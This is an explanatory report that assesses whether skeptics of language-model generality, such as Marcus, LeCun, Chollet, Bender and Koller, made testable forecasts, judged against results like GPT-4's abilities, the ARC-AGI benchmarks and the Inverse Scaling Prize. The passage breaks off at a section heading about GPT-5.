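# Did skeptics of language-model generality make falsifiable predictions?

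## What the dispute is about and what makes a prediction testable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since OpenAI announced its model GPT-3 in May 2020, researchers have argued over what this method can achieve. In this report, skeptics are people who think language models lack some ingredient of intelligence that making them bigger will not supply. Proponents expect larger or further-trained models of the same kind to avoid most of the failures that skeptics point to. Both camps have made forecasts, sometimes betting money on them. Judging whether the skeptics' forecasts could have turned out wrong, and whether they did, requires first knowing what the skeptics were claiming.

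### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes how language models are usually built. Developers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, on billions of words from the internet until it can answer a prompt with a list of probable next words. People then score samples of its output. The developers train a second network to predict those scores and use its predictions to tune the first network toward answers that people like.

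That recipe has no step specific to chess, law or arithmetic, so the argument is about generality, the ability of a system built on a language model to handle tasks unlike those in its training, across many domains. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described levels of such ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). At the lowest level, local generalization, an image classifier recognizes cats in photographs it has not seen before. Broad generalization would let a household robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet thought only living things had reached it. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of tasks that humans face.

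The word "new" is ambiguous. Chollet asks whether a situation must be new only to the system or also to the people who built it, since a developer who foresees a puzzle can program in the answer. The problem is worse with language models because their training text is so vast that outsiders often cannot tell whether a task is new to the model. Sometimes the training data contains the test question or a close copy, which researchers call contamination.

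The scaling hypothesis is the view that more parameters, data and computing power will keep producing new abilities without a new kind of system. A few early neural-network researchers already held a version of it, and in 2020 it gained a measured basis. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text outside its training set, falls along a smooth curve as any one of these three inputs grows, so long as the other two do not hold it back. A common form of the curve is

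$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of the input, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how fast the returns come. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, $\alpha$ is small in many language-model experiments, and it varies enough between experimental regimes that the curve is a local fit and not a universal theorem. Small here means expensive. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and halving that part would take roughly a million times the computing power.

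The hypothesis also claims that lower loss keeps turning into new abilities, and GPT-3 made people take this claim seriously. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had designed it to. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, read this as support for the old and radical idea that intelligence is just simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Gwern also asked how anyone could predict which ability would emerge when, and had no answer. So the proponents' position has a gap too, because the curve forecasts loss, which few people care about, but not when the abilities they do care about will appear.

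Scott Alexander put the case more plainly in 2022 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asking why, if GPT-2 could answer 20% of the reasoning questions one might ask a human and GPT-3 could answer 40%, some later GPT shouldn't answer all of them. Alexander made up the percentages for the sake of argument. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether the ability to model the world grows out of ever larger pattern-matching, and claimed only that nobody had ruled it out.

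### What the skeptics hold

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks language models lack a world model. *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) defines this as a stable internal record of some set of things that the system updates as they change. An ant uses one to track its own position as it wanders, so that it can walk straight home. A chess program has one in its table of which piece stands on which square. Marcus argues that language models have only statistics about words. These are enough for a chess opening, where millions of recorded games run the same way, but not for the middlegame, where positions are mostly new and the models start making illegal moves. In Marcus's best example, ChatGPT correctly explains that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then makes that move in a game. Marcus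 accepts one solid counterexample, a 2023 finding that a network had built an internal model of the board in the game Othello, but still defended the general thesis in a December interview with Marketplace (2025).

A single illegal move could be a slip, so a better test is to change the environment and see whether the model can adapt. In one such test, described in Quanta Magazine, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a language model that could navigate Manhattan and blocked 1% of the streets at random. The model's performance collapsed. A system with a consistent street map could have routed around the closures, so this model had probably stored a patchwork of local guesses instead. That is good evidence about this model, but a later one would have to be tested again.

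Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, argued in a 2022 essay with Jake Browning, which The Decoder summarizes, that language holds only a small part of human knowledge and that much of the rest, like the knowledge of animals, is in neither words nor symbols. A system trained only on language would therefore stay far from human intelligence "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 LeCun still held that language models are not the future of AI. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he grants that the models are useful and have a market, but denies that they will lead to human-level intelligence. By Gamble's summary, though, LeCun now objects to any system that learns by predicting sequences of discrete tokens (the small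 units into which developers chop text and other data). The 2022 argument doesn't apply to a model that also trains on images, but the newer one may.

Chollet's objection is to what language models do with the information they take in. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he called a language model a "big interpolative memory" and distinguished two things that people call reasoning. One is recognizing a familiar kind of problem, fetching the stored template for it and filling in the new values. The other is building a new procedure on the spot from pieces of old ones when no template fits. He said the models can do the first but not the second. In his view, more training adds templates, and so adds skill, but no stock of templates amounts to generality, because the space of possible tasks is infinite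 and the world keeps changing.

Patel asked why it matters that the model only works inside its training data if that data covers everything people do. He also asked whether bigger models are intelligent if they pick up ever more general patterns. Chollet agreed that they pick up more general patterns but said this isn't intelligence. At that point they disagreed partly about how often real tasks fall outside everything on record and partly about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Only the first question can be tested.

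All three theses describe what goes on inside a model, or what its training leaves out. None of them rules out any particular behavior until its holder names something the model will therefore be unable to do. Alexander complained that Marcus had never named a kind of reasoning problem that GPTs could never solve, and suspected that Marcus would call a model a giant lookup table even if it solved them all. Chollet had openly taken a similar position in 2019, writing that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. This position is respectable, but it means that a model can master chess, law exams, or anything else with a fixed syllabus without contradicting a skeptic who holds it.

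The models' uneven performance makes the inference harder still. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models do very well on some problems and then fail on others that look much the same, whereas in people one skill is often a guide to related skills. A model's success or failure on one task is therefore weaker evidence about the next task than a person's would be.

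### What a resolvable prediction needs

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this requirement to separate sciences such as physics from Freudian psychoanalysis and Marxist social criticism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. To settle a dispute, both sides must also agree on whether the observation has occurred. A resolvable prediction therefore specifies a system, a task, a threshold, a date and a judge clearly enough that both sides would accept the outcome.

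The complaint that language models can't play chess could be turned into a testable prediction that, by the end of 2027, no publicly available language model will complete 100 games against the program Stockfish without making an illegal move. The model would have to play without help from a chess program and without running code, and an arbiter accepted by both sides would check the logs.

Every clause there rules out a way to dispute the result. If the model were allowed to run code, it might write a short program to keep track of the board. Proponents would then count a success, while skeptics would answer that they had been recommending hybrid systems all along, meaning language models combined with explicit symbolic parts such as code execution, search or a proof checker. Without the number 100, one side would cite a clean game and the other a bad one. Without the date, the prediction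 could never be settled in the skeptic's favor.

A testable prediction needs an agreed standard for judging it, because the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already amount to artificial general intelligence because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a psychological test battery or on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under an economic definition, it could not be settled without data on whether the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge, but "better than the average human" clearly leaves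 open which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions. These details need to be fixed before the results arrive, because a party that chooses them afterward can choose whichever ones favor its side.

### Never-claims and persistence claims

Most skeptical forecasts take one of two logical forms, and the form does a lot to decide how the forecast will fare.

A never-claim is a prediction that models of some kind will not do a stated thing. An example is "No language model will ever finish a game of chess without an illegal move", which a single completed game with no illegal moves would refute. Without a deadline, a never-claim can be refuted at any time but never confirmed.

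A persistence claim holds that people will still find failures of some kind. "The next language model will still make illegal moves at chess" is a persistence claim, and one illegal move seems to confirm it, no matter how many clean games came before. The arithmetic is lopsided. If a model fails on a share $q$ of prompts, independently each time, then the chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ tries is

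$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a model fails 1% of the time, 300 tries will produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. If the model is ten times more reliable, 3,000 tries will do the same. The claim that a model will fail at least once, given enough tries, is true of a model that fails one time in three and of one that fails once in a thousand, so we learn almost nothing about which we have when the claim comes true. Alexander turned down a bet of roughly this kind in 2022 because he expected the failures too.

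A prediction that a model will keep making some error can be proved wrong if it states a failure rate ("an illegal move in at least 20 of 100 games") or limits the search ("an illegal move within the first ten games"). Predictions without such limits can still matter, because one error in a thousand is serious if the system is approving medicines. But they are poor evidence that a whole approach has stopped making progress.

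The trouble with predicting that a program will never do something is that people can still defend the underlying idea after the prediction fails. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that strong would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, proved him wrong. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that the prediction had been thoroughly disproved, but that Hofstadter was still "profoundly right" that a reasoner who can step outside the game has powers that a mere game-player lacks.

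### Stakes and scores

A bet implies a probability even if the bettors never state one. Someone who risks 3 units to win 1 gains 1 with probability $p$ and loses 3 with probability $1-p$, so they break even on average when $p = 3(1-p)$, or $p = 0.75$. A person who takes this bet expecting to profit must think their chance of winning is above 75%, and whoever takes the other side must think that chance is below 75%. In general, the break-even probability is the amount at risk divided by the sum of that amount and the possible winnings.

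The odds a skeptic will accept help show how confident they are. A skeptic who calls something impossible but will bet only at even stakes has revealed no more than a belief that it is less than 50% likely. This inference is weak when the sums are small, because people also bet for publicity or fun.

Where a forecaster does state probabilities, the usual yardstick is the Brier score. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, one takes the gap between each stated probability $f_t$ and the outcome $o_t$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all $N$ forecasts:

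$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, and it fails to happen. The first scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the second $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Had it happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages worse than that would have done better to shrug. (Glenn Brier's original formula from 1950 runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these figures, which is worth checking before comparing scores from different places.)

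Because the score squares the error, and lower is better, forecasters who overstate their confidence can expect a worse score. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.33 by saying 0.9 to sound more certain. A flat "never", read literally, is a forecast of 0. It earns a perfect score of 0 as long as the event has not happened, and the worst possible score of 1 once it does.

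## Claims that language models would never do a stated thing

One of the clearest claims that language models would never do a stated thing concerns adding three and five. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and generated five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM [language model]".

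### The octopus test

The sum was an appendix to a much larger argument. Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which is a set of pairs $(e, i)$. Here $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, something outside language that a speaker can use $e$ to convey. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ back to $i$. A language model, in their usage, is any system whose only training is predicting strings of text. It sees expressions and never intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them, however much text it gets.

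They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering as B. It handles small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

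Bender and Koller also tested their bear example on a real model. They gave a mid-sized GPT-2 a plea for help against a bear from a man with only sticks, followed by the opening of a survivalist's reply. They printed the first five continuations, none of which would have helped him. One advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another recommended placing the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear".

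The argument makes one claim about a model's internal state and another about its behavior. Guerzhoy (2024) spells out the second in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, writing that the octopus's shallow understanding would necessarily show once the questions got complicated enough. But *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", meaning that a model that handled the bear scenario would not thereby pass a test of understanding. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't say how sensitive, so whenever a model passes, one can reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

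The arithmetic claim has no such hedge, and it failed more than a month before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 results in May 2020. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when the prompt included a few worked examples, and about 77% right with no examples. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Chatbots can now answer the bear question too, with standard advice such as backing away slowly and looking large. They are a less clean test because developers also train them on people's ratings, and it is disputed whether such a model is still "pure".

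GPT-3 refuted the example but not the thesis, under the definition of meaning above. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof "straightforward and convincing" under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning links language to a reality outside it, and a system has access to the world only through language, the conclusion follows regardless of the system's test scores. For the same reason, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* objects to papers that cite the argument as evidence of a particular weakness in recent models that better training might fix.

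The supporting argument about behavior is weaker. Bender and Koller considered whether enough text might let the octopus reply convincingly without learning meaning. They answered that people constantly come up with new things to say, so it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can't learn a general procedure. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training text for the three-digit additions in their test and found fewer than 1% of them, yet the model answered about 80% correctly, so it had not memorized most of those sums.

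In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs for specific programs. They thought that asking it to run a program would be "patently unfair", because nothing in the code explains how to execute it. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these, but only if a human developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked models to predict what short Python functions would return. Code Llama, a Meta model trained to predict code and other text, got 46% right without being equipped to interpret unit tests, which is far from reliable but much better than Bender and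 Koller's argument implied was possible.

Bender and Koller did name one result that would seem to contradict them: translation software trained only on separate text in each language, with no translated pairs, matching software trained on such pairs. In the next sentence, however, they wrote that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but it means they could have accepted such a result without changing their minds.

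*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a newer reply, disputes the premise that text contains only form. It reviews evidence that models trained on different kinds of data, including text, images, sound and brain signals, arrange concepts in similar ways internally. If so, the statistics of text already carry some of the structure of the world, which the paper calls implicit grounding. The octopus could then know a good deal about coconuts even if it couldn't pick one out of a pile of objects.

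### The object on the pushed table

Yann LeCun made a narrower claim of this kind in January 2022, in his second interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said anyone can tell that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful the model, even a "GPT-5000".

In the rest of that conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he objected to relying on language as the source material. He thought people overrate language as a basis for intelligence, and that the best AI systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons and no words. He gave the example of a teenager learning to drive beside a cliff, who already knows what turning the wheel would do and doesn't have to drive off a few thousand times to find out. He supported prediction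 as a way to learn, calling filling in gaps "our best shot at the moment", and hoped to do it with video. He also thought it quite possible that intelligence is just statistics of a particular kind.

LeCun's claim about the table held for about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4, released in March 2023, handled this kind of physical reasoning easily. LeCun's reason was that the information is absent from text, but one can infer it from the many written descriptions of trays, carts, trains and spilled drinks. That weakens the objection that GPT-4, which could also accept images, was not the text-only system he had in mind. The claim also became harder to test fairly, since transcripts of the interview put the question and its answer on the web for later models to train on.

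LeCun has a general explanation for successes like this. He told Gamble that language models accumulate and retrieve facts, and look smarter over time because they grow more familiar with the questions people ask. One can test this by changing the situation, as researchers did with the map of Manhattan. For example, one could ask whether the object still moves with the table if someone yanks the table away sharply, if the table is bolted down, or if the object hangs from the ceiling and only brushes the surface. A model that has only a stored answer should get these questions wrong, so a model that gets a large, freshly written set of them right has learned something about pushing tables.

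In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun still argued that models of this type are not the way to superhuman intelligence. The reason he gave Gamble is that a small child has already taken in about as much raw information through its eyes as the largest models get from text. That may be right. But he had used the table as an example of something text can't teach, and text seems to have taught it, which should make his thesis somewhat less credible even if it doesn't refute it.

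### Forecasts about GPT-4

LeCun put no probability on his claim about the table. Users of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people interested in AI, did better in 2022 when they tried to name the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do, because several of them attached probabilities. Five of the users' forecasts show how outcomes can vary.

The most precisely specified prediction concerned a new board game. Its author was about 90% confident that if someone invented a game as complex as chess and explained the rules in text, GPT-4 would play worse than an average person who learned it the same way. The prediction did not apply if the model was trained on that specific task or if GPT-4 took more than two years to appear. It was very probably right, since GPT-4 could lose track of the pieces even in ordinary chess. But testing it would require a new game and a group of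 human beginners, and apparently nobody ran that test.

Another user was 90% sure that GPT-4 could not answer the question "What is today's date?" GPT-4 couldn't on its own, but ChatGPT, which most people used to access it, answered correctly because OpenAI inserts the date into hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. Whether the forecast was correct therefore depends on whether it covered the model alone or ChatGPT, which the user hadn't specified.

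A third forecaster put 85% on GPT-4 being unable to tell what a picture made of typed characters shows. Researchers who tested this in 2024 found that GPT-4 recognized about a quarter of single letters and digits drawn that way, which is far better than guessing among 36 options but much worse than a person would do. The prediction was closer to right than wrong, though not clearly correct.

The fourth forecast gave a 95% probability that GPT-4 would be unable to contribute to "the core cognitive tasks involved in AI programming". This one was wrong. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia had GPT-4 write reward functions, the code that scores how well a learning robot is doing, for 29 simulated tasks. GPT-4's functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. Designing reward functions is skilled work in AI research, so only a very narrow reading of "core" would exclude it.

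The last of the five predictions, made with more than 99% confidence, was that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a typical gaming computer. This was correct, partly because OpenAI never released the model for anyone to try running on one.

If one person had made all five forecasts, their Brier score would depend on how the date question is counted. Counting it as a hit gives about 0.19, which is better than answering 50% to everything, and counting it as a miss gives about 0.35, which is worse. The choice between the two depends on a detail about hidden instructions.

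An earlier thread on the forum, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, has a bigger problem of scope. When one participant objected that nobody can constrain a product that doesn't exist, another defined GPT-4 as a model with "GPT" in its name, released by OpenAI before the end of 2022, with at least ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has not disclosed its size, so on a strict reading of that definition, none of the forecasts ever became testable.

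One participant would have been surprised to see GPT-4 multiply five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy, and another extrapolated from GPT-3's scores that this would take about 400 trillion parameters. They were right about GPT-4 by itself, which got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right when Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested it in 2023. But once OpenAI let it write and run code later that year, it could easily do long multiplication.

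A different participant in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* predicted that GPT-4, given the text of a school science book, would correctly answer no more than half of the end-of-chapter questions. The participant predicted 1% for questions that require putting ideas together. The examples came from a fifth-grade textbook, and one was whether you would weigh the same on the sun as on Earth. GPT-4 later earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit, and the second-highest grade on the chemistry and physics exams. Nobody ran the exact test, but the forecast was very likely wrong.

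### A word puzzle and a Hollywood film

In 2023 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a puzzle that is easy for people but was hard for the models of the time. The task is to write 20 words that include exactly two cases of a word appearing twice in a row and exactly two of a word appearing three times in a row. One solution is "cat cat dog dog tree tree tree cup cup cup" followed by ten different words. When someone tried the puzzle on ChatGPT, it used letters instead of words on the first request, produced only 18 words on the second, and succeeded on the third. In another attempt it used fillers such as "unique8" and could not identify the user's objection.

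A published puzzle can leak into training data, or developers can patch a particular failure, so Taylor's forecast for 2025 was that models might solve this exact prompt but probably wouldn't solve "something nearby that's easy for humans". Taylor also kept seven similar problems private. This is a stronger safeguard than Scott Alexander's in *My Bet*, where he added a similar example of his own to each of Marcus's old prompts. Taylor expected the best language model to fail at least half of the eight problems at the end of 2024. A more optimistic participant gave even odds that by then nobody could design such a task in an hour.

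*2025 in AI predictions* records Taylor's self-evaluation of the forecast as "False", because Taylor had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Taylor could have used the word "nearby" to defend the forecast, since enough searching usually turns up some small puzzle that a model gets wrong, but did not. Reasoning models are still language models, so the success came from the kind of system the forecast was about. However, Taylor had called the puzzles some of the easiest things that models failed at, and had said that solving them early would be only a modest reason to expect faster progress. The miss is therefore stronger evidence against Taylor's sense of timing than against any theory of what language models lack.

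José Luis Ricón set out to name things that AI would not do by 2026 in "Images and Words: AI in 2026", a November 2022 essay on the blog Nintil. Ricón offered to bet up to $5,000 on each and put the chance of losing at under 5%. One was making a Hollywood-quality film from a prompt with no further human help. Eyes and sails appeared and disappeared in the output of video models of the time, and Ricón doubted that such models could keep a whole film consistent without better representing objects as persistent.

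The essay supports this with arithmetic. If a film has $N$ frames and each is good with probability $p$, independently of the rest, all of them are good with probability $p^N$. Ricón took $N$ to be over 10 million, so a 90% chance of a flawless film requires $p$ of about 0.99999999. But a two-hour film at 24 frames a second has only 172,800 frames, which lowers the required $p$ to about 0.9999994. Even that is too strict, because a model that draws a face correctly in one frame is likely to do so in the next, and audiences forgive small errors. Ricón acknowledged that frames are not independent, and admitted wondering whether the whole thing was "all vibes" with arguments attached.

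The film forecast has nonetheless held up so far. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 26% chance that AI would be able to turn a prompt into a complete, polished film by early 2028, so they did not think it already could. Ricón was too pessimistic about programming. In 2022, OpenAI's coding model Codex did not produce a playable version of the card game Set in about six attempts, and Ricón thought a roughly 30% chance of sophisticated AI programming by 2026 was much too high. As of late 2026, models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

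It is less clear what either result shows about understanding. Ricón proposed that a system understands addition if its accuracy stays flat as the numbers get longer, and accepted that a Python interpreter passes this test while GPT-3 does not. A language model that hands the sum to Python would also pass. Ricón foresaw this and added that if such a model then failed to handle a plus sign in another context, it hadn't understood addition after all. In the essay, Ricón also admitted to not knowing how to update if the bets went wrong.

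### ARC-AGI

A benchmark can also amount to a claim that language models will never do something, if a skeptic builds it from tasks that the theory says they can't do. François Chollet published the best-known example in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, such as by filling in every closed shape or extending a line until it hits a wall. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Each task has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept some tasks private so that nobody could train on them. LeCun was asked about the test on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 and said it was too far outside his radar to be relevant in the short term.

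Chollet holds that language models fetch stored templates and can't build new procedures, which implies that they should do badly on this test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said the scores were low because each task is new to the model. Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% within a year would be on the way to general intelligence. Chollet answered that it quite possibly would be, but that he really wanted to see a model do it after training only on basic knowledge of that kind. He had therefore tentatively accepted a threshold and stated his reservation before the result came in.

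Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished tasks within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included public ARC tasks in o3's training data, so Chollet's reservation applied. He called the jump a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but denied that o3 was generally intelligent. The version OpenAI released the following April was a different, cheaper model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

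Whether this refuted Chollet depends on what o3 was. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning and chose among them, which would be the sort of addition he had said was necessary. OpenAI researchers described it as a language model with further reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If they are right, the proponents were correct that further training of the same kind of model would work. The flat scores up to GPT-4o still support Chollet's narrower claim that making models bigger without teaching them to reason at length would not solve ARC.

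He also predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, even with heavy computing power. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and the released o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting. It was a good prediction, numerical and made in advance. But it supported the thesis only until February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. The leading models scored below 1% at launch, while people could solve every game. Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are little evidence of how well models will eventually do. Skeptics are entitled to write a new test once models do well on the old one, but the first two tests were also meant to isolate the ability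 that models lacked. Models took more than four years to go from a near-zero score to a high one on the first test, and less than one year on the second.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In most of these cases, the skeptic expected bigger models to stay bad at something. In 2022, a group of researchers, many of them worried about AI safety, launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which bigger models do worse. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none was strong enough for a first or second prize.

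One winner, hindsight neglect, shows how a larger model can do worse. The prompt describes people taking bets and asks whether each made the right decision, which depends on the odds and not the result. In the worked examples, good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with someone who takes a terrible bet and wins. A small model answers more or less at random. A larger one follows the pattern in the examples, where the answers match the outcomes, and confidently answers that the lucky gambler chose well.

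That explanation suggests that the decline might stop once a model can do the harder calculation. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested all eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on the remaining one it rose throughout. Extending the contest's downward curves to larger models of the same kind would therefore have given wrong predictions on seven of the eleven tasks. GPT-4 later got hindsight neglect, one of the tasks, entirely right.

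The organizers were looking for warnings that a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training, and had not promised that the trends would continue. A task can serve as such a warning even if a later model recovers. The four declines that survived should also carry more weight than a failure seen in a single model, because they held across a wide range of sizes. Wei and colleagues found that giving a worked example, or letting the model reason in steps, weakened some of the downward trends further.

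## Predictions that failures would persist

In his best-known forecasts, Gary Marcus predicts that the next language model will make the same kinds of mistakes as the last one. He published seven such predictions on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and he has judged later models by them ever since.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus guaranteed that the new model would blow minds, but he also predicted flaws. He first predicted that GPT-4 would still be "a bull in a china shop", making a significant number of stupid errors that nobody could foresee. A model with very few errors would have proved him wrong, but he didn't define "significant", and users were about to type millions of prompts into GPT-4. The prediction came true within a month of the release. As Marcus recounts in *GPT-5 and irrational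 exuberance*, Microsoft's chatbot Bing, which ran on GPT-4, accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an op-ed that reported the opposite.

The second prediction was that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable. Marcus expected GPT-4 to solve many individual items from older tests but to make mistakes in longer and more complex scenarios. The prediction about older items could have been wrong, but it was correct. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of his problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3. This result doesn't count against Marcus, because he predicted it. The rest of the prediction was much harder to falsify. He wrote, for instance, that GPT-4 would "occasionally" give dangerous medical advice, which a couple of bad answers among millions would confirm.

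Third, Marcus predicted that hallucinations, fluent statements that the model has made up, would still be common and easy to induce, and they were. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to give factual answers in internal tests. But Marcus had not stated a rate, so his prediction was compatible with any improvement short of nearly eliminating hallucinations. He also expected bad actors to eventually copy much of GPT-4 and drop its safeguards. By 2024 anyone could download models about as strong as GPT-4.

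Marcus's fourth and most practical prediction was that developers would not be able to connect GPT-4's output directly to a database or a virtual assistant and get predictable results. One working product could have been strong evidence against this, but he was right about the early GPT-4. When OpenAI tested how well its models followed complicated data formats, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored under 40%. In August 2024, a version of GPT-4o scored 100% with the help of added software that blocked any output that would break the format. The combination is a modest hybrid system, so Marcus could claim some credit for the fix. The added software doesn't stop the model from making the wrong request in the correct format, which was his other worry.

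Marcus's fifth prediction was that GPT-4 by itself would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), beat Meta's program Cicero at the negotiation game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or make a robot as versatile as Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. Each claim could have been proved wrong, and none was, although apparently nobody tested GPT-4 against Cicero. Marcus risked little, since few people expected a chatbot to drive.

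In the sixth, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would not reliably follow a shared set of human values, that some of its advice would be very bad, and that people would find concealed bias within days or months. All three parts came true on any ordinary reading. The prediction about bias has a rough deadline, but it is hard to say what would have refuted the one about values, because people don't agree on what those values are. When a reader raised this, Marcus granted that there was no perfect consensus but thought there was enough to get started.

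Marcus's seventh prediction was that AI researchers would shift their focus, within a decade, from scaling language models to combining them with other techniques, and that historians writing in 2043 would conclude that the field had overemphasized language models. Nobody can settle that yet, but he already sees signs of it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small games without instructions, and that it kept a compact symbolic description of each game as it played. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating. It would support his prediction if OpenAI's engineers had built the symbolic part in, but if the model learned to write such descriptions in training, it supports the scaling hypothesis at least as well. As Marcus noted, OpenAI had not explained how the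 system works.

In spring 2023 Marcus wrote that the flaws he had predicted would persist had all done so. That is fair for the first six predictions. But in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, he described GPT-4 as clearly better than earlier models, though only in quantity and not in quality. The predictions contain no quantities, so they were poorly suited to measuring that improvement.

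### The same list for GPT-5

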